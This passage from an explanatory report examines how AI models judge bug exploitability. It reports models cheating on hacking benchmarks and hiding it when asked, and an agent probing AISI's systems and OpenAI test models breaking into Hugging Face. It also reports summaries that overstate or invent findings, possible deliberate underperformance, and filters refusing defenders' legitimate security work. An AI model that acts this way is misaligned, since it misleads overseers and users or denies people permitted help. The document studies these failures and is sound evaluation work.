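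To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some estimate of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If that holds for bugs too, a model may overstate a finding despite some internal sign of doubt.

### Facts about how people run the software

Models sometimes overstate results because they lack the information needed to judge whether a bug is exploitable, such as how operators had set up their Temporal servers. But supplying such facts is not always enough, since models ignored the network policies in AWS's environment-gated challenges.

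A missing fact also doesn't explain the model's confidence, because the model could write "critical if strangers can get accounts, otherwise low." Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts to test whether its models acknowledge such gaps. One set refers to something that isn't there, such as a file the user forgot to attach. The other contains requests to run a command or read a file when the model has no tool to do so. The table shows how often each model avoided inventing the missing material.

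| Model | Missing attachment or other reference | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |

On 13% of the prompts in the second set, Mythos 5 led the user to believe that it had run a tool it didn't have. In a bug report, such an invented result would look much like the fake debugger session that curl received. Anthropic built that set from prompts that Opus 4.6 had failed, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. Still, Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on both sets, although it has more knowledge. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more likely to attempt an answer.

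### Cheating on security tests

In a test such as ExploitGym, the agent has to capture a flag, so it can't score by bluffing as it might in a written answer. But an agent that can't find the intended solution can still score by getting the flag some other way.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheat on hacking challenges. The researchers gave 22 models from seven companies 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles with hidden flags. Each model tried every challenge three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a strict warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A run counted as cheating if the agent went after the answer itself instead of solving the puzzle. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program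 checked all the records, and a person settled the remaining disagreements between them.

| Instruction | Challenges with attempted cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Challenges passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Strict warning | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no challenges in that condition. Stronger models cheated as much as weaker ones.

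"Cheating" is a harsh word for the behavior in the first row, because nobody had told the agents which routes were off limits. The second row is better evidence of rule-breaking, since the agents there still tried to cheat on almost a fifth of the challenges.

Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges when given no instruction about cheating, but only two of them without cheating. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 11, nine of them cleanly, so its true ability was much closer to ten than to two. One model did nothing useful when given this instruction, and the researchers excluded that run. The other 21 models passed a total of 205 challenges without the instruction and 204 with it, so they could probably have solved many of the challenges on which they cheated.

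The strict warning that a flag obtained by cheating will not count resembles the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Attempts fell by more than half compared with the milder instruction. However, the warning also spelled out what was forbidden, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from that of clearer rules.

Neither instruction stopped all cheating. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass after the strict warning, and in seven cases an agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Models responded very differently. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of challenges with no instruction and on none with the strict warning, whereas one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried on 17.4% in all three conditions. Each model had only one run per challenge and condition, and the researchers estimate that differences of up to four challenges between two runs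 could be due to chance.

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating, in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, partly because the new study defined cheating more broadly and counted failed attempts.

These rates don't transfer directly to triage, because Cybench's puzzles are public and have known answers, while an agent can't look up the answer for a newly found bug. But an agent can still satisfy a check without attacking the target, as XBOW's agents did, and a flag obtained that way doesn't show whether the bug is exploitable.

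### What models say when asked

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked models whether they had cheated on its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than 50% of the time.

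CyberScoop lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. An AI monitor searched the records for cheating and may have missed some, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower limits.

CyberScoop's claim that the models deceive their own users goes further than the evidence. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. An agent that openly describes a forbidden action but calls it acceptable has still told the user the most important fact, unlike one that leaves the action out.

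Reading the models' written reasoning didn't solve the problem either. The models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

In one case, a mistake in the set-up made a test impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems instead of reporting that it was stuck, and was so persistent that it set off a security alert. One would expect this from an agent whose training never rewarded admitting failure, though a single incident can't establish the cause.

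Anthropic got more encouraging results in a similar experiment. It gave models problems to solve on its internal systems and left the answers where the models might find them. When it later asked whether they had seen leaked information, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. The two results are compatible because Anthropic asked about a specific fact, while AISI also recorded whether the model thought it had done wrong. Users may get a more truthful account by asking "Did you read this file?" than by asking "Did you cheat?"

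Wording also affected reporting in Anthropic's experiment, where all the models became less likely to mention using leaked information in their final explanation when the instructions called it cheating. A rule against shortcuts may therefore make any that an agent still takes harder to spot in its report. Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about 25% of cases even when told to report any it saw.

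### Summaries of unfinished work

Agents can work for hours, and most users rely on the final summary rather than reading the whole record. Anthropic tests how honest these summaries are by showing a model the record of a coding session in which something went wrong, such as a failed test, a missing feature, or a design decision the agent made without asking. Anthropic then asks the model for a status report or a description of the change, sometimes after praising the work. The summary counts as dishonest if it omits the failure.

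Digital Applied (2026) read these rates from a chart in the system card: 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with extra safeguards) and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. That is a very large improvement, but neither the high figure nor the low one describes ordinary use.

Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had written a misleading summary, so Sonnet 4.6 would probably do better on typical work. Fable 5 could do worse than 4.6% in practice, because the test sessions were shorter than real ones with similar failures, and Anthropic expects these failures mostly in long sessions. The model was also summarising another model's work, not its own. Anthropic believes that the ranking of models carries over to real use, but does not claim that the percentages do.

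We also learn little from the test about how plainly a model describes a problem. In a related experiment, Anthropic hid flaws in data or in the code that analysed it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed all of them. One script counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected it, while Mythos 5 kept what it called the script's "convention" and mentioned that this lowered the average. The user could learn of the problem from either report, but would more easily overlook it in Mythos 5's.

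Anthropic used Claude to look for clear mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 41 of them (4.6%), Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three (0.3%) it invented important details. These shares may understate the problem, since Claude could have missed some mistakes and many of the uses may have involved no failure to report.

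One of the three inventions concerned security. A user was looking for bugs in a new feature for storing passwords and access keys. Mythos 5 reported that one customer's requests might go through with another customer's keys, because the system's choice between two keys of the same name was "indeterminate". It had opened a session to test this but never ran anything in it. When the user questioned the claim, the model checked, found the session empty and admitted that it had never looked. A less attentive user would have had an invented vulnerability in the final report.

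Newer models have no directly comparable result, and the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate test of code summaries. It reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. However, the model is less honest under pressure and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it considers the harm low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these newest models communicate more clearly than earlier versions, but a clear report can still be wrong.

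Results on coding summaries should carry over to the factual part of a security report, such as which attacks the agent ran and whether the program crashed, but much less well to the verdict on whether the bug is exploitable. The record of a coding session includes any failed test, and an honest summary only has to repeat it. But when an agent finds no exploit, the record doesn't show whether one exists. An agent could describe every attempt truthfully and still wrongly conclude that the bug is a dead end, or see a real crash and wrongly infer code execution.

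### Whether the same pressures make models give up

Opus 4.7 often gave up in ExploitGym with most of its time unused. Scoring that rewards guesses would seem to prevent this, because an agent has no reason to stop if another attempt carries no penalty and might succeed.

Developers may penalize attempts during training, though, to make models quick and cheap to run. If an exploit earns one point and each further attempt loses 0.02 points, an agent should stop once it thinks the next attempt has less than a 2% chance of success. It will stop too early if it underestimates its chances or overestimates the penalty.

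Anthropic saw signs of the second mistake in Mythos 5. When asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively, the model ran one search, reported that nothing relevant existed and stopped. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words suggested a concern about running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. In a long programming session, the same tool produced descriptions of tiredness when the model decided to wind down. The model's own text mentioned neither reason. These are two selected cases, and Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

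Saving effort could explain why an agent stops looking for an exploit, but not why it then calls the bug "not exploitable" instead of writing "I found no exploit in 14 minutes". Scoring that gives a point for each right answer and nothing for "I don't know" could explain that. If 100 bugs each have a 30% chance of being exploitable, answering "exploitable" every time would earn about 30 points, and "I don't know" would earn none. Answering "not exploitable" every time would earn the most, about 70 points, but would dismiss about 30 exploitable bugs.

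Unequal penalties would change this. A missed vulnerability does more harm than a wasted check, so a wrong "not exploitable" might lose nine points and a wrong "exploitable" only one. The model should then answer "exploitable" only when the chance that a bug is exploitable is above 50%, and "not exploitable" only when it is below 10%. For the 100 bugs at 30%, the best answer becomes "I don't know".

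So the same kind of scoring can encourage false alarms when a model estimates that a bug is probably exploitable, and can encourage it to dismiss exploitable bugs when it estimates that they probably aren't. ExploitGym gives no points for verdicts, so any such habit in Opus 4.7 must have come from training.

At least some early stopping is a habit that users can influence. Automatic messages to keep going helped GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its newest generally available model, still includes advice for users whose agent ends its turn before finishing the work.

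## What accurate verdicts mean for misuse

Valsorda points out that attackers have to sort bugs too. A truthful "I found no exploit" can save a maintainer or a criminal a week of work on a dead end, so better verdicts help both sides, though not equally.

An assistant that wrongly dismisses exploitable bugs hurts defenders more than attackers, who need only one bug that works. Suppose a program has 40 suspicious bugs, four of them exploitable, and the assistant dismisses two of the four. An attacker can still use either of the other two, while a defender who trusts the same verdicts fixes those two and leaves the dismissed ones exploitable.

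Overstating a bug's exploitability can hurt attackers more than maintainers. Both lose time testing an exploit that doesn't work, but an attacker who tries it on a live server may also set off an alarm. Frequent overstatements also make it hard to leave an attacking agent unattended.

### Claude's errors in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

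Claude also "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic doesn't say how many false claims Claude made, but its example suggests that checking them may not have taken long. In it, Claude spends one to four hours scanning a target, writing an exploit and testing it, and a person takes two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Only a handful of the 30 or so attempted intrusions succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's errors, the victims' defences or its own bans stopped the rest.

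Some outsiders doubted that Claude had added much. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

### Attackers who test what the model tells them

AI models' false claims about bugs protect potential victims only while attackers believe them or spend a lot of time checking them. Beginners are the most likely to believe them. When the security company Forescout tested more than 50 models on small hacking exercises in early 2025, 55% failed the harder of two bug-finding tasks and 93% failed the harder of two exploit-writing tasks. Forescout warned that the models' confident tone could mislead inexperienced attackers, who were also the most likely to rely on the models.

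A year later, every model that Forescout tested completed the bug-finding tasks, and half of them wrote working exploits. The best ones no longer needed complicated prompts. A beginner with such a model has fewer wrong answers to catch, at least on simple targets.

More capable attackers now have their systems check whether a bug is exploitable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group had Claude look for flaws in network appliances around the clock. Claude took the software apart, proposed a vulnerability, wrote an exploit, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab, and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

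Other attackers used simpler checks. A Russian-speaking criminal's agents retested each finding to see whether it gave access before adding it to a report. A French-speaking activist had agents vet findings from several AI models and built a test set-up for an exploit that then worked on at least four websites. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group automatically tested stolen passwords and keys in large batches, a check that would have caught the useless login details of 2025.

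These are much the same methods XBOW and Cloudflare use to filter their own findings, and they work for attackers for the same reason. The attackers in these cases got useful results without Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so they did not need the most accurate model available.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how many attackers check their results this well. People still picked the targets and reviewed the results. But fewer attackers may need to build such checks themselves, because free attack frameworks now provide much of what these checks require. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate their AI tools rather than in technical skill.

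Attackers can test a bug in a lab only if they can get a copy of the software. They can buy a network appliance or download a browser, but they can't get a company's private thumbnailer. To check a claim about that program, they have to send photos to the real server, where someone may notice. An assistant's overstatements should therefore remain a nuisance to attackers for longer when the target is custom-built software.

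Some false claims make no difference to an attacker. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the code included a severity score that the model had invented. The score might have wasted a maintainer's time, but the exploit still worked. The criminals' mistakes in using the exploit probably did more to disrupt their plans than the invented score did.

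### How verdicts distort danger assessments

Developers test how well a model writes exploits before deciding who may use it. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access to it. If a model gives up on bugs it could have exploited, as Opus 4.7 may have done in ExploitGym, the test makes it look safer than it is. If its reported exploits don't work and nobody checks them, it looks more dangerous than it is.

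Evaluators can catch false claims fairly well. ExploitBench automatically reruns every exploit, and a separate program scans the records for other forms of cheating. Cheating can still inflate scores and do damage. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that two OpenAI models, while being tested on ExploitGym without safety filters, broke out of their test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

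Giving up early is harder to detect, because a missing exploit looks the same whether the model couldn't write it or didn't try. Evaluators can prompt the model to continue, as in ExploitBench's nudged variant, or give it more attempts. Anthropic's SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), counts the best of eight attempts, so giving up early on one doesn't determine the score. It uses 12 real thefts reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

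Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit one of the harder contracts. It did much worse in ExploitGym, where it had one attempt per bug. Early stopping may have hidden some of its ability there, but the gap could also reflect the different skills that smart contracts and memory errors require.

Wang and colleagues list further reasons why ExploitGym's scores may be too low. They gave all the models nearly the same instructions, which may have suited some better than others, and supplied no specialised tools for writing exploits. A determined attacker could tailor the instructions and add such tools. The scores are best read as a minimum for what a model can do, since a failure doesn't establish that the model is harmless.

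Evaluators also need to know why a model failed.

| Reason for failure | What the record usually shows | How an evaluator can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent tries, then stops or fails for a mistaken reason | Allow more time and attempts, and compare other models |
| Refusal | The agent declines, or a filter cuts it off | Switch off the filters and count refusals separately |
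| Deliberate underperformance | Often the same as an honest error | Change what the model is told about the purpose of the test and see whether its score changes |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can while presenting the result as a real attempt. To test for this, an evaluator might give a model the same bugs twice, but say the second time that a high score would delay its release. If the score repeatedly falls only when the model gets that warning, honest error is a poor explanation. ExploitGym included no such comparison, so Opus 4.7's early exits aren't evidence that it was hiding anything.

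Forescout's 2025 tests show why evaluators should record the type of failure. One task was to find an overflow much like the thumbnailer's in a program that copies a user's input without checking its length. All 16 open-source models failed. Four reported no vulnerability, six reported an irrelevant one that did not exist, and the other six gave general advice or unusable output. On the easier exploit-writing task, ten gave made-up steps that made no sense and only one refused. A single failure rate would have hidden the difference between missing a real bug and reporting a false one.

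### What happens when the filters are on

Developers limit misuse partly by training models to refuse and partly with filters, which are separate systems that block a request or an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their filters for ExploitGym's main results, under programmes for approved researchers. Models could still refuse because of their training, and GPT-5.4 did so on 4% of the tasks.

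Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it had used a single tool. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and was still exploring when the run ended. None of the attempts made progress towards an exploit, although GPT-5.5 had exploited 120 of the bugs without filters.

This is a strong result against someone who openly asks for an exploit, as in the standard prompt. It doesn't show how the filters would handle a person who disguises the request, as the spies of 2025 did. It also doesn't show how often the filters block legitimate work, because every block counted as a success in this test, and a maintainer checking whether a crash is exploitable would make much the same request.

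### Researchers locked out of their own software

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped it during the repair. He says Claude also refuses to check whether attackers could adapt published proofs of concept to work against his services, which is a question about exploitability.

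Security professionals have the same complaint. Models may refuse even when the software's owner has given permission, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting. In the article, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains that it is hard to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter that allows code reading but blocks exploits therefore leaves researchers with weaker verdicts, because the model judges a bug without testing it.

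Refusals can seriously hinder defenders during an attack. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse data from the break-in, but they refused. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to plan for refusals.

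Some of the researchers in Antipov's article use AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools, and the filters rarely affect them. Others would avoid cloud models even without the filters. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so the company Crowdfense prefers to look for bugs and write exploits with models on its own machines.

### Trusted access and its limits

OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit misuse by checking who is asking, OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Approved users get fewer automatic refusals, but bans on plainly harmful work still apply. Cheng and colleagues argue that verification lets Anthropic block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off people who are securing their own software.

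According to Antipov, OpenAI lets approved users find and triage vulnerabilities, analyse malicious software and check that a fix works. Developing an exploit, even under controlled conditions, requires a higher level of access. A researcher with basic approval can therefore ask whether a bug looks exploitable but may not be able to have the model prove it.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in, which was too late for the first analysis. Applying can also be a burden for smaller teams. The engineer who wrote the techtipsy post complains that Anthropic takes several business days to respond, asks for an identity document, ends any special protection against storing his data and may still reject his application. Researchers told TechCrunch that even after approval, the same request could get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third.

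In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that developers should go further, offering their best security capabilities widely and watching for abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers and can check software before releasing it. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services that monitor and block them, since downloadable models are only months behind.

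Anthropic's September report counts against part of this argument. State-linked spies and criminals relied on Claude, some for weeks or months, and several used stolen access keys to make their activity look like a customer's. Attackers have also tried to reach restricted models through companies with special access. But the same report supports Saxe's case for monitoring, since Anthropic could study and shut down these operations only because they ran on its service.

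Developers also have political reasons for caution. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos and Fable, partly because of a report that people could get around their safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

### Refusing openly or giving a false verdict

An assistant that decides not to help with an exploit could refuse openly or falsely claim that the bug is not exploitable. The false claim has some appeal as a defence because an attacker who believes it may drop a promising bug, while one who gets a refusal knows to try another model.

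Rules from two developers, however, discourage models from deceiving users. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model may decline without giving its reasons but should be open about declining, and presenting a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort counts as dishonesty. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, by default prohibits models from misleading users.

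These rules also make practical sense. A false verdict misleads only people who don't check it, and the attackers in Anthropic's September report checked. A maintainer with three free hours a week is more likely to accept the verdict, close the bug report and leave the vulnerability unfixed.

The damage would also affect truthful verdicts. For example, an assistant might assess 100 bugs, 30 of them exploitable, and correctly identify 24 of the 30 and all 70 dead ends. Half of the requests look suspicious to it, and whether a request looks suspicious is unrelated to whether the bug is exploitable.

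| Response to the 50 suspicious requests | "Not exploitable" verdicts | Wrong verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Always answers "not exploitable" | 88 | 18 (20%) |

When the assistant refuses openly, the researcher knows which 50 bugs still need investigating. False verdicts hide 15 more exploitable bugs among the 88, with nothing to identify them. Once researchers learn that the assistant sometimes gives false verdicts, they have reason to doubt all 88.

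An open refusal could in principle help an attacker by signaling that the bug is worth pursuing. That would be a real problem if the assistant refused only after working out that the bug was exploitable. But GPT-5.5's filters were usually triggered before the agent had examined anything, so those refusals showed only that the request looked like an attack.

Some responses fall between a refusal and a false verdict. Claude Fable 5 passed security questions to an older model, according to AsiaOne. The older model may answer honestly and still miss an exploit that Fable 5 would have found, so a researcher has to know which model produced the verdict. An incomplete answer can also mislead. If an assistant leaves out the attack it considers most dangerous and truthfully reports that the others fail, the reader will probably conclude that the bug is a dead end. The assistant could withhold the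 same details without giving that impression by saying, "I tested three approaches and left out a fourth for safety reasons."
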